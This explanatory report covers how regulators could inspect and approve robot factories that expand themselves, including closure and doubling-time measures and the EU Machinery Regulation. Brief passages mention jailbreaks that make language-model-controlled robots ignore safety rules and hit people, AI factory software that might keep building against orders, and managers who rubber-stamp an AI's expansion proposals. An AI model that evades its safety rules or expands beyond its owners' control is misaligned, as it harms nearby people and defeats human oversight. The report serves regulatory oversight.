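# Safety Inspection and Government Approval of Factories That Build Robots and Expand Themselves

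## Factories that build robots, and how governments check factories

A self-expanding factory is an automated plant that uses some of the robots and machinery it makes to enlarge itself or build more plants. None exists in full, but robot makers have used robots in their own production since the early 1980s, and in 2025 and 2026 makers of humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape) began to plan or try the same with their products. If a plant began to expand this way, government officials would have to decide whether it was safe to start, run and enlarge. No known law deals with such plants by name, so officials would have to use existing rules for machines, workplaces and hazardous sites.

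### Robots at work in robot factories

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers, has the longest history of building robots with robots. In September 1980 it announced a $38 million plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots, and production began in January 1981. Freitas and Merkle record in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that FANUC planned for only 100 supervisory staff and that the plant ran one or two of its three daily shifts unattended. FANUC expected to more than quadruple the plant's output within five years with a workforce of 200, partly by using robots from its own line. The plant failed commercially and eventually closed. At a successor plant that opened in April 1998, a two-armed robot with a vision sensor and six force sensors assembled smaller robots.

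Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, reported that FANUC had more than 2,700 robots at work in 20 factories at the foot of Mount Fuji. The International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750000th robot* put the company's output at about 8,000 robots a month and its capacity at 11,000. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots carry out every step in building and testing the amplifiers that drive its motors, and the machining halls can run unattended through nights and weekends. Finished robots move to a test area and are tested automatically. People still work alongside collaborative robots (arms designed to share a space with people) to assemble spindles and heavy parts. FANUC gives no overall figure for the human share of the labour. The closest figure comes from the old plan for the Yamanaka plant, which called for fewer than a tenth of the workers an ordinary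 machine factory would need for the same output.

The newest case is in Liuzhou, in southern China, where the humanoid maker UBTech started a plant on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives its planned capacity as 10,000 robots a year. UBTech's own Cruzr robots unstack pallets, load and carry there, alongside human staff. According to UBTech's description, relayed by 曹 (2026) in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, collaborative arms, power-assisted manipulators, driverless carts and rotating worktables handle final assembly. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that human workers also take part in this stage, and that no humanoid in Liuzhou builds another from start to finish. At one robot every ten minutes, the plant could reach its planned annual capacity without running at night,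 in about 1,670 hours, or roughly 210 days of a single eight-hour shift.

In 2025 the US company Figure published *BotQ*, its plan for a factory that could build up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year. The plan called for humanoids, under human oversight, to assemble components and move goods between stations by the end of that year. By April 2026 Figure had delivered over 350 robots and had shown that it could finish one an hour, on lines with more than 150 workstations. Its account of the increase in production does not mention humanoids working on the line.

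The robots' lack of skill may explain the gap. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), Reuters describes a training centre, also in Liuzhou, where people in headsets steer humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates. A novice trainer might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer might need 50. Tang Wenbin, who heads the robotics venture Yuanli Lingji, told an industry panel in March that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working."

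Output is still climbing. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports an industry body's finding that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa gives the same number for robots produced, with more than 100,000 expected for the year. An earlier report put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400, but neither report disclosed its counting method, so the two shipment figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

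Sales figures for humanoid robots depend heavily on what counts as a humanoid. Gasgoo reports that UBTech sold 16,123 in the first half of 2026, but only 921 of them were full-size. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* cites a much lower count from the International Federation of Robotics of about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Buyers wanted many of those to generate training data, and carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten.

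Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million in use in 2025 and more than 600,000 new installations that year. Chinese factories made about 635,000 between January and July 2026, according to official statistics in Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*. The Chinese figure is so high that it probably includes kinds of machine that the federation leaves out.

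### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The phrase "robots making robots" can describe a plant that runs without workers, makes robots, makes the machines it consists of, or decides on its own expansion. These properties raise different safety questions, and most plants with one of them lack the others.

Running without workers is the most familiar feature of these factories. Freitas and Merkle describe an IBM keyboard factory in Texas where no one touched the product during manufacture, though a few engineers and technicians stayed on site to support the machines. For a regulator, fewer workers means fewer people at risk, but also fewer people to notice a hazard such as a fire.

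A factory that builds robots may use people, machines or both to do the work. The Chinese companies Leju and Dongfang run a line that produces a humanoid robot every 30 minutes, with 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*. It would still be a robot factory if people did every step by hand. The main safety question is whether the robots are fit to send to customers.

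To make its own equipment, a factory needs much more than a robot production line, because it also contains machine tools, presses, cabling, controllers and test rigs. Yamazaki Mazak, a Japanese machine-tool maker, partly does this. Its automated machining systems cut components for the same kinds of computer-controlled machines that make up those systems. FANUC is also well advanced and uses robots to build robots, controllers and machine tools. The usual measure of this ability is closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a plant can make. Humanoid robot makers still buy many of their parts from suppliers. Figure had to approve hundreds of suppliers before it could raise its output.

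No known plant decides on its own expansion, though the idea is old. Between 1973 and 1976, Japan's trade and industry ministry supported a study of unmanned manufacturing. The imagined factory would be run by ten people instead of about 750, and the study's goals included the capability "of expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction." Today's factory software does less. The system at Liuzhou, for example, schedules production, distributes materials and monitors quality, none of which involves deciding to build another hall.

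A self-expanding factory must make at least some of its own machines and use them to expand. It may still employ hundreds of people, and a board of directors may still approve every extension. An official who hears that a factory "builds itself" should ask separately whether it makes its own machines, whether it uses them to expand, how many people work there, and who approves extensions. A plant with human managers needs very different controls from one whose software orders its own extensions, even if their machinery is identical.

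### The harms at issue

| Harm | How it could come about | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to workers and visitors | A robot hits, traps or falls on someone | Observed with industrial robots; makers know of no serious injury from a humanoid |
| Harm to neighbours and the environment | Fire, fumes, waste, noise | Observed in ordinary factories; the effect of rapid growth is an inference |
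| Faults copied into every new robot | A bad design, part or software update reaches the whole fleet | Observed in mass production; inheritance from one robot generation to the next is a forecast |
| Growth or action that the owners or the state cannot stop | Software goes on building against orders, or an intruder takes control | Forecast; researchers have got single robots past their safety rules |

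Industrial robots have long caused accidental injuries. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of robots under AI control, cites several reports that injuries rose after industrial robots came into workplaces. There is little evidence about humanoids. Makers told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed, though one had kicked a small child during a performance in China. This is weak reassurance, because few humanoids work close to people yet. Those made by the Oregon company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and one that loses power can topple onto someone nearby.

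Neighbours of a robot factory face much the same hazards as neighbours of other metalworking and electronics plants. FANUC has die-casting and paint shops, and Figure has a battery line, so the assessment should cover hot metal, paint fumes and battery fires. The unusual risk would come from rapid growth. A plant that doubles its capacity on the same site may also double the amount of material that can burn or leak, without being any farther from nearby houses.

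The risk of copied faults is partly documented. At Figure, a little over 80% of robots passed the end-of-line tests at the first attempt, and the rest needed correction. The tests caught those faults, but a fault that no test covers could go out with every unit. Software can spread a fault even faster because Figure can update its entire fleet at once, though it can send out a repair just as quickly. If the robots then built more robots, a badly calibrated arm could pass its error on to the next generation. In today's plants, people and separate test equipment guard against this.

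The case for worrying about unstoppable growth comes from forecasts. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. It argues that a country that led in this could gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world, and that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity depend on new physical infrastructure under its control. The argument assumes AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and the trainers in Liuzhou are a long way from achieving that.

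Losing control of a single robot is a more immediate risk. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which commercially available robots inherited a weakness of the language models that control them. The right prompt can make the model ignore its safety rules, and an attacker could then make the robot run into people. A factory full of such robots would need protection against intruders long before anyone had to worry about the factory's AI pursuing its own goals.

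### How states check industrial safety

Before a machine or plant goes into use, a state can rely on the maker's own declaration, require a certificate from an outside body, or forbid the activity until an authority permits it. The state can also send inspectors once work is under way.

The maker's declaration is the lightest of these. The maker compares the machine with the legal safety requirements, keeps the evidence on file and signs a statement that the machine complies. The authorities normally see the file only if they ask for it. European law uses this method for most machinery and calls the procedure before signing "conformity assessment". The method is fast and cheap, and the people who do the work know the design best, but they also want to sell the machine.

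To certify a machine, an independent organisation examines its design, tests a sample or audits the maker's quality system. In the European Union, member states designate these organisations, which are called notified bodies. Certification adds an independent check, but the maker usually pays the organisation that does it. One certificate for a design can also cover thousands of identical machines, so if the organisation misses a fault in the design, all of those machines will have it.

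Under a permission regime, an activity may not begin or continue until an authority approves it. Nuclear power stations work this way. The operator has to make the case for safety, and the direct cost of delay falls on the operator rather than the public. The authority needs staff who can judge that case, which is expensive and, for a new technology, sometimes impossible. Some robot exports will also need permission, because of their military uses. 24 Chasa reports that from 29 December 2026 exporters in China will need a licence for certain legged robots and for some robotic joints, software and technology. The licence requirement does not cover the manufacture of robots.

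In inspection after the fact, an inspector visits a working plant, on a schedule or after a complaint or an accident, and can order changes or seek penalties. American workplace law relies heavily on this method. The inspector sees real conditions, which no file can fully describe, but only on the day of the visit and sometimes only after someone has been hurt.

Most factories are subject to several of these checks at once. A European plant might contain robot arms with a manufacturer's declaration and pressure vessels with an outside certificate, hold an emissions permit, and receive a labour inspector every few years. This combination works tolerably well because the plant changes slowly. Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules already fit poorly for robots that are highly autonomous and keep learning, because those traits disrupt the usual testing methods. They recommend mandatory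 testing and certification designed for such systems. In a self-expanding factory, the robots might change their behaviour after approval, and the building, the number of machines and the stock of hazardous material would change as well.

### The example plant

A hypothetical plant makes the scale of the problem easier to calculate. It has 1,000 robots that each work 8,000 hours a year, and it doubles its productive capacity every 12 months. No company runs a plant like this.

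A year has 8,760 hours, so each robot stands still for about a month a year for charging, repair and testing. Together the robots work 8 million hours a year, as much as 4,000 people each working a full-time year of 2,000 hours. If the number of robots keeps pace with capacity, there are 2,000 after one year, 4,000 after two and 8,000 after three. At a constant growth rate, the plant adds about 59 robots in its first month and 112 in its twelfth.

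At its design capacity, the Liuzhou plant could supply the first year's 1,000 robots in a little over five weeks, but doubling productive capacity also takes machine tools, floor space and electricity. The 12-month doubling time is an assumption, in line with Forethought's tentative estimate of about a year for the early doublings of robots that build robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took about six years to double. An inspector who visited the example plant once a year would find that it had doubled in size since the last visit, and that half of its robots had never been seen by an inspector.

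## Measuring how far a factory can reproduce itself

Few factories will double in a year, so a regulator's first task is to find those that might. It can measure a plant's closure, which shows how much the plant depends on outside suppliers, and its doubling time, which shows how quickly it can grow. Closure alone does not predict growth, since a plant that buys half its parts can still grow fast while its suppliers deliver, and one that makes almost everything it needs may never expand.

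### Closure by mass, by kind and by information

The idea of closure owes much to a NASA study group that met in summer 1980. The group's *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) sketches a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, dig up soil and make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for a complete copy. The group called its figures crude estimates. It defined closure by imagining the whole factory taken apart into a heap of items. The factory can reproduce itself without help only if it can make every item in the heap.

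Closure by mass is the share, by weight, of everything needed for a copy that the plant can make itself. The NASA group also used the Tukey ratio, which is the weight of outside supplies divided by the weight of everything needed for a copy. A plant with 95% closure by mass has a Tukey ratio of 5%. Earlier studies had found that particular kinds of space manufacturing could reach 90–96% closure, though none of those factories would have copied itself. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamins a body needs in small amounts but cannot make.

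If each robot in the example plant weighs 70 kg and the plant reaches 95% closure by mass, the 1,000 robots it adds in its first year weigh 70 tonnes and include 3.5 tonnes of bought-in parts. If 11% of robots wear out each year, their replacements need roughly another half tonne of bought-in parts. One lorry could deliver all these parts in a single trip, but the machine tools for the expansion would need bought-in parts as well.

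Closure by kind counts types of part and ignores their weight. If a robot has 1,000 types of part and the plant buys 200 of them, closure by kind is 80%, even if those 200 types make up only 5% of the robot's weight. Closure by kind is a better guide than a measure based on weight to whether a plant could keep producing without outside supplies, because one missing type is enough to stop production. Freitas and Merkle point out that the count depends on what qualifies as a part. A motor that counts as one type when it arrives complete may count as dozens when it arrives in pieces. A regulator would have to publish a standard parts list, because otherwise each operator would choose the one that suited it.

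Closure also depends on whether raw materials are counted. The lunar factory would have mined its own, but most factories on Earth buy steel, copper and plastic. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came unusually close to the lunar model, with iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations. According to Freitas and Merkle, it made nearly 100% of the parts for its cars. A robot plant that makes 95% of its parts from purchased metal has high closure if the regulator counts only parts, and almost none if the regulator traces everything back to the ore. Operators should report both figures. River Rouge's closure was for cars, and a factory cannot expand by making cars, so the figures for a robot plant should cover its own robots, machine tools and other equipment.

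Information closure is a factory's ability to direct all its work without outside help. The NASA group gave the example of a lunar factory supervised by people or computers on Earth, which would have only partial information closure. A plant on Earth might rely on an AI model that runs on another company's servers. This is as much a dependence as a need for outside chips, but it would not show up in the weight of the plant's imports or in customs records, so an inspector would have to look for it in software licences and contracts for remote computing.

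A plant that can make every type of part may still not make enough of them, or make them fast enough. The NASA group treated quantity and speed as separate tests. A workshop that can make any gearbox its robots need, but only 100 a month, cannot double a fleet that needs thousands.

Closure is only one aspect of self-reproduction. Freitas and Merkle list 137 properties by which self-copying machines can differ, in 12 groups that run from the source of instructions to the ability to evolve. Most of these concern designers, but a regulator could use a handful: the number of part types, the number of bought-in parts, the precision those parts require, how finished they are on arrival, who directs the copying, and whether an outsider can veto it. Freitas and Merkle classify essentially all of today's factories as systems that make products but cannot copy themselves.

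### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Chips are the standard example of a part that is easier to buy than to make. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. To make a few kilograms of chips, a plant would therefore need many tonnes of new equipment, which it would then have to make too.

Trying to make chips could even reduce a plant's closure. Suppose a 1,000-tonne plant can make 950 tonnes of itself, which gives it a closure of 95%. It then buys a 200-tonne chip line that it cannot copy, and the line lets it make one more tonne of its own parts. The plant now weighs 1,200 tonnes and can make 951 of them, so its closure has fallen to 79%.

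Precision bearings present the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since the machines that grind them also run on precision bearings. The NASA group described the general pattern, in which a machine added to make a missing part may itself contain parts the factory can't make. The list of required parts eventually ends if each part requires, on average, less than one new part to make it; otherwise it never ends. The list for all the factories of an industrial country together must be finite, but nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

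Raw material needs also rise steeply as a factory approaches full closure. The NASA group calculated that processing 2 to 14 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of useful output would give more than 90% closure for all three lists of chemical elements it tried. Full closure would take 45 kg for a design with 18 elements and nearly 3,000 kg for one with 84. The group concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest. These quantities apply only to lunar soil, but the economic case for importing is stronger on Earth, where chips and bearings are easy to have delivered. A commercial plant has little reason to seek the last few per cent unless its owner fears losing suppliers, so heavy spending on them is a reason for inspectors to look more closely.

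### What an inspector can count

A regulator could estimate most of these figures from records factories already keep. The most useful figure is the number of robots and machines the plant has made and kept. An inspector can list the serial numbers of everything the plant has made, remove those it sold or scrapped, and compare the rest with the machines on the floor.

Inspectors can check that count against invoices for bought-in parts. The example plant needs 3.5 kg of these parts per robot. If it reports 1,000 new robots but has bought 7 tonnes of parts, it has either stocked enough for another 1,000 or made robots that it has not declared. Customs records can confirm some of the purchases, because chips and bearings have their own tariff headings. These records don't show parts bought from domestic suppliers or chips imported inside finished control units.

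Electricity use is harder to disguise. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt. At that rate, the example plant's robots would use 8 million kilowatt-hours over 8,000 working hours a year, and twice as much once the fleet had doubled. Furnaces and presses may use far more than the robots, so the plant's total use is a poor guide to the number of robots. A sustained rise in electricity use without a matching rise in sales is a better warning sign, although a new product or a hot summer could also cause one.

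### How fast a plant can double

The growth of a plant that reinvests its output depends on how much machinery it makes, how much it keeps and how much wears out:

growth rate = (output per unit of capital × share reinvested) − wear

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate

The example plant's capital is the value of its robots, machines and buildings. Each year the plant makes machinery worth 100% of its capital, reinvests 80% of that machinery and loses 11% of its capital to wear. Its growth rate is therefore 1.00 × 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69 a year. Its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by 0.69, or almost exactly 12 months.

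The growth rate depends heavily on the share of output reinvested. At 50%, the growth rate falls to 0.39 and the doubling time rises to 21 months. At 11%, the plant only replaces what wears out. An owner can change this share with a single decision, so a plant that has sold nearly everything for years could begin to expand quickly without any new technology.

The formula uses amounts of money, and a plant can buy parts that it cannot make, so low closure does not by itself slow growth. The formula also assumes that new machines start work immediately, which real machines do not.

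### Estimates for robots and for whole economies

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar) gives two rough estimates of how quickly robots could multiply. Both assume today's machinery, run by cheap and plentiful AI with human-level physical skill.

One estimate of doubling time compares the value factories produce with their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years if all of that value went into new capital. Davidson and Hadshar expected slow construction and the cost of replacing human labour to lengthen this, but thought round-the-clock work would outweigh the labour cost. They also expected better management by AI to shorten it by a factor of two to four, and arrived at a doubling time of roughly a year or less. The same data suggest that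 the assumptions for the example plant are optimistic, since with the average US ratio of output to capital, and the same reinvestment and wear, it would take about 30 months to double.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would earn back its cost in five months. But that price assumes existing factory space, and rapid growth would require building new factories in a hurry. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raised the estimate to one to two years, then lowered it to about a year by removing the cost of human planning and design. They gave this method less weight. They also have limited confidence in their overall estimate, since the main text suggests a doubling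 time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years".

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used much more detailed data and reached a similar answer. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel, and what equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder replaced human labour in these tables with the cost of robots and computing. He then used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. Physical output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if half of it were available for reinvestment.

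The longer account in *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, with robots at $30,000 each, output would double in 1.2 years at today's operating hours and in about 10 months if plants ran around the clock. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, doubling would take just over two years at today's hours. Machinery would also have to rise from 1% of the economy's output to 17%. The estimates therefore describe an economy devoted to growth, and are little guide to how soon the present economy could become one.

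Both estimates depend on AI and robots that can do all the necessary work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" limit the growth that automation brings, because a few tasks that improve slowly can hold back all the others. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That works only if most workers can learn the remaining task, which is not true of approving a fire-safety design, for instance.

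### Construction, permits and supply

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the usual time to build a factory at one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average delay between installing materials and starting production is about half the construction time, since some materials go in at the start and some just before the end. The table applies such delays to the example plant and assumes that machinery earns nothing and does not wear until it starts work.

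| Average delay before new machinery works | Doubling time, 80% reinvested | Doubling time, 50% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 21 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| 12 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 24 months | 26 months | 39 months |

With ordinary construction times, the example plant would double in 16 to 20 months. It could double in 12 months only if it had empty halls ready for the new machines. Binder's model of the whole economy is less sensitive to construction delays. Even with a two-year delay for buildings and none for equipment, the doubling time is about 17 months.

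Neither estimate includes a separate delay for permits. In the formula, a permit has the same effect as slow construction if finished machines must wait for it. An operator who applies a year ahead may lose no time, and one who applies for several factory extensions at once could build them in quick succession. A regulator therefore cannot assume that its paperwork will slow a well-prepared company.

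The economy's first doubling would take longer than later ones. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled the shift from today's US economy, using energy production as a proxy for its size. With half of output saved and an average delay of six months, the first doubling took 4.3 years and the second took 2.3. Machinery production could double within months because it starts from a small base and can draw on the rest of the economy. The same is true of a single robot plant, so it could grow much faster than the economy around it, and nobody could detect this from national growth figures.

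The most serious doubt is whether the supply of bought-in parts can keep up with growth. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that production of the most advanced chips might be too complex to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required and that extra production could make up for long lead times, but conceded that the question needed a closer look. A fixed yearly supply of chips would stop a single plant from doubling every year. If the example plant could obtain only 3.5 tonnes of bought-in parts a year, it would add at most 1,000 robots a year and have no more than 4,000 after three years, instead of 8,000.

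### Which plants need special oversight

Ralph Merkle, who wrote the 2004 survey with Freitas, has long held that regulation should focus on the ability to reproduce. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, quotes his view that self-replicating systems "can and should be appropriately regulated", while devices that cannot replicate call for no more than normal concern. Merkle was discussing molecule-sized machines, which people feared could multiply on their own in nature. His argument applies less strongly to a robot factory because it needs electricity, refined metal and a building.

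Another objection is that ordinary industry already reproduces itself. American factories collectively made the machines that fill them. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper on the same lunar design, wrote that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate." If the law covered every system that can reproduce with human help, it would cover the whole economy.

The need for human labour has, however, limited how fast factories can multiply. Binder points out that building more factories today is of little use without workers to staff them, and that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots can supply the labour, owners can reinvest far more. Merkle's principle should therefore be narrowed to plants that use their own output to expand quickly with few people. A regulator could look for such plants using any of four triggers.

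| Trigger | How an operator could avoid it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Closure above a set share | Buy a few finished modules; split the plant between companies | Machine-tool makers; simple machines that assemble ready-made blocks |
| Doubling time below a set limit | Store new machines and install them later; expand under other company names | Almost any new factory in its first years |
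| Software decides on expansion | Have a manager sign whatever the software proposes | Software that reorders spare parts |
| Site or fleet above a set size | Spread the plant over many small sites | Car factories and large warehouses |

Closure can be a misleading measure. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two imaginary desktop factories with the same range of products. One makes tiny building blocks from simple chemicals and assembles them, while the other only assembles blocks bought ready-made. The simpler machine could easily copy itself because it consists entirely of blocks. The more capable one could not, yet it would be far more valuable to a hostile government. The article concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a test of risk. That conclusion is too strong for a regulator worried about growth, but the comparison is a good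 reason not to rely on closure alone.

Doubling time is a closer measure of the danger, but a rule based on it also needs a minimum size, or it would cover a workshop that grew from two machines to four. A rule based on size alone would cover many ordinary plants and miss self-expanding factories that are still small. The seed factory NASA proposed for the Moon, for example, was only 120 metres across, with an area of a little over a hectare.

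Machine-made decisions are the hardest to verify. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer Evan Malone, who asked whether a factory is more self-replicating if people carry out an AI's commands or if robots carry out people's commands. People who follow an AI's orders provide little oversight unless they can refuse. An inspector could check whether managers make the decisions themselves by asking how many expansion proposals they received in the past year, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected. A manager who approved 200 proposals within minutes and rejected none would be leaving the decisions to the AI.

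A combination of triggers would work better than any single one. As a starting point, special oversight could apply to an operator that keeps more than 10% of the robots and machinery it makes in order to expand, not counting replacements for worn-out equipment, and that is on course to double its capacity within 24 months. A company may need about that long to build one ordinary factory. The calculation should cover every site under common control, including robots that the operator sells to a partner and leases back. Oversight should also apply, however fast the operator is growing, if software has authority to commit money or materials to expansion.

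These proposed thresholds would not cover known factories. Even if FANUC had installed all of the roughly 2,700 robots in its own plants in a single year, it would have kept less than 3% of its output that year. The example plant, which reinvests 80%, would qualify immediately. The Foresight Institute's advice on nanotechnology, that rules obstructing legitimate work encourage evasion, also applies here.

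Closure would help regulators decide how strict the oversight should be. If a plant needs regular deliveries of chips, cutting them off can stop its expansion. Freitas and Merkle recognise this dependence as a safety mechanism, but a stockpile can let the plant keep expanding without deliveries. In the example plant, the bought-in parts for all 7,000 robots added over three years, excluding replacements, weigh 24.5 tonnes, about one full load for a large lorry. An operator's annual report should therefore state how many months of expansion its stock would support.

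## Applying European machinery law

An operator could set off all four triggers proposed above and still face no special procedure in Europe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It deals with machines that could hurt people, and has no rule on closure, doubling time or the number of machines on a site. Officials would have to apply it to a self-expanding factory one question at a time, and several answers depend on how the operator describes the plant.

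### Is the plant one machine or many?

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine is normally an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, powered by something other than human or animal effort. Every robot, press and lathe in the example plant fits this definition. Article 3(1)(d) also treats a group of machines as a single machine if they serve the same purpose and are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole".

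The example plant might qualify as one machine, because all its machines help to make robots and equipment and one software system may direct them. But a shared work schedule connects machines only loosely. If the machining hall stops, the assembly hall may only run short of parts, whereas a robot that feeds a press can injure someone if the press moves at the wrong moment. The definition does not limit size or specify how close the connection must be. A sensible reading would treat each group of machines with shared safety controls as one machine, and the plant as several such groups.

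The rules for expanding a factory depend on whether its robots count as one combined machine or as separate machines. The manufacturer of a combined machine must assess the risks that arise when its parts interact. The safety controls must work coherently across the whole machine, and the stop controls must also stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Extending the factory then changes an existing machine. If every robot is a separate machine, each can start work on the basis of its own technical file, and this law requires nobody to assess how 1,000 of them behave together. An operator who wants to expand quickly would prefer that reading, so an inspector should check the wiring to see which machines share a stop circuit or a safety controller.

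### Who is the manufacturer?

When a plant's robots build a lathe and the plant keeps it, there is no sale and no supplier. Under Article 3(18)(b) of the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use is its manufacturer. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) confirms that such a machine must comply before it goes into service, even though it never reaches the market. The manufacturer must be a natural or legal person, so it cannot be a robot or software. If an AI designs the lathe and robots build it, the company that runs the plant is still responsible, and someone must sign the declaration of conformity on its behalf.

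Before the lathe's first use, the company must complete the conformity assessment against the safety requirements in Annex III, sign the declaration and attach the CE mark, which indicates compliance with EU law. It must keep the technical file and declaration for at least ten years. Authorities can ask for the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The company does not have to tell any authority that an ordinary machine exists.

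Paperwork grows much more slowly than the plant because one declaration covers a whole model. If the design stays the same, a single file could cover the 1,000 robots that the example plant adds in its first year and the 2,000 it adds in its second. Each robot needs its own CE mark, but another robot could attach it. The company must finish the assessment before it first uses the machines it keeps, so the plant could build and store robots for months before then.

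When the risks justify it, manufacturers must test samples of machines "made available on the market", but this duty does not cover machines that a company builds and keeps for its own use. The company must still have procedures to keep its series production in line with the law. The exemption is odd, because in a plant where robots build robots, sample tests would be one of the better defences against copied faults.

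### Can the operator claim an exclusion?

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, and also machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". Because the exclusion depends on the purpose a machine was designed for, the Regulation still covers a general-purpose humanoid robot that an army buys. A plant that made only military robots could claim the exclusion for the robots, but probably not for the ordinary lathes and presses used to make them.

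An operator might also call its first plant an experiment. The research exclusion covers machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A small seed plant on a university bench could qualify, but this is implausible for the example plant, where each robot works 8,000 hours a year. A pilot plant that begins in a laboratory and keeps growing is harder to classify. The exclusion sets no maximum number of months or machines, so the operator should have to say in advance when the experiment ends.

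The regulation also excludes information technology equipment that EU electrical law covers, such as the servers that run a plant's planning software. The robots that receive orders from those servers must still have safe controls.

### Which procedure applies?

Under Article 25 of the Machinery Regulation, the procedure that applies to a machine depends on whether it appears in Annex I, a list of higher-risk products.

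| Kind of machine | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | Module A: the maker's own checks and declaration | None |
| Annex I, Part B | Module A if the maker follows recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise as for Part A | Only without such standards |
| Annex I, Part A | Modules B and C together, module H, or module G | Always a notified body |

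In module B, a notified body examines the design and at least one specimen. The maker then declares under module C that the machines it produces match the approved design. Module H requires a notified body to approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, from design to final testing. Module G requires each machine to be verified, which would mean 1,000 verifications in the example plant's first year.

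Most robots and machine tools are not in Annex I, so their makers can use module A. Automation can also take a machine off the list, because Part B includes certain metal presses and plastics-moulding machines only if they are loaded or unloaded by hand. If robots do all the loading and unloading, such a press needs only the maker's declaration. This makes sense for preventing injuries to hands near moving parts, but it means a plant without workers has fewer machines on the list than an ordinary one.

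Part B also includes detectors that sense people and logic units that carry out safety functions, both of which robots need. Their makers could avoid a notified body by following standards, but those standards first need official recognition. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, heard in April that the Commission had not yet made its first decision to list standards under the new law. A plant that builds these devices into its own robots may not need the standards. The law defines a safety component as something its maker places on the market separately, and Part B has no entry for the same device inside a finished robot.

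Part A does have such an entry, but only for machine learning. Four of its six categories are mechanical: drive shafts of a certain kind, their guards, vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The other two cover safety components and embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety ...". To qualify, a system must therefore use machine learning, evolve by itself and protect people. An AI that designs new halls, orders parts and tells robots to build more robots could meet the first two conditions, but it does not protect anyone from a hazard, so it does not bring in a notified body, however much authority it has.

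A system that stops a robot arm when a camera detects a person has a safety function. If it uses machine learning and continues to learn during operation, it belongs in Part A. Even then, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) confirm that the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the rest of the machine. The Machinery Expert Group endorsed this reading in November 2025, and it closely follows the wording of the law.

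The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear, because the regulation does not define it. Many vision systems learn from examples at the factory and then stay fixed. On a narrow reading, such a system does not evolve by itself, so its maker does not need a notified body. A broad reading would cover any behaviour that came from machine learning. The narrow reading fits the words better, but it is awkward when a company retrains the system every month and sends the new version to every robot. The robots' behaviour then changes as often as that of many machines that learn while in use, although no robot changes itself.

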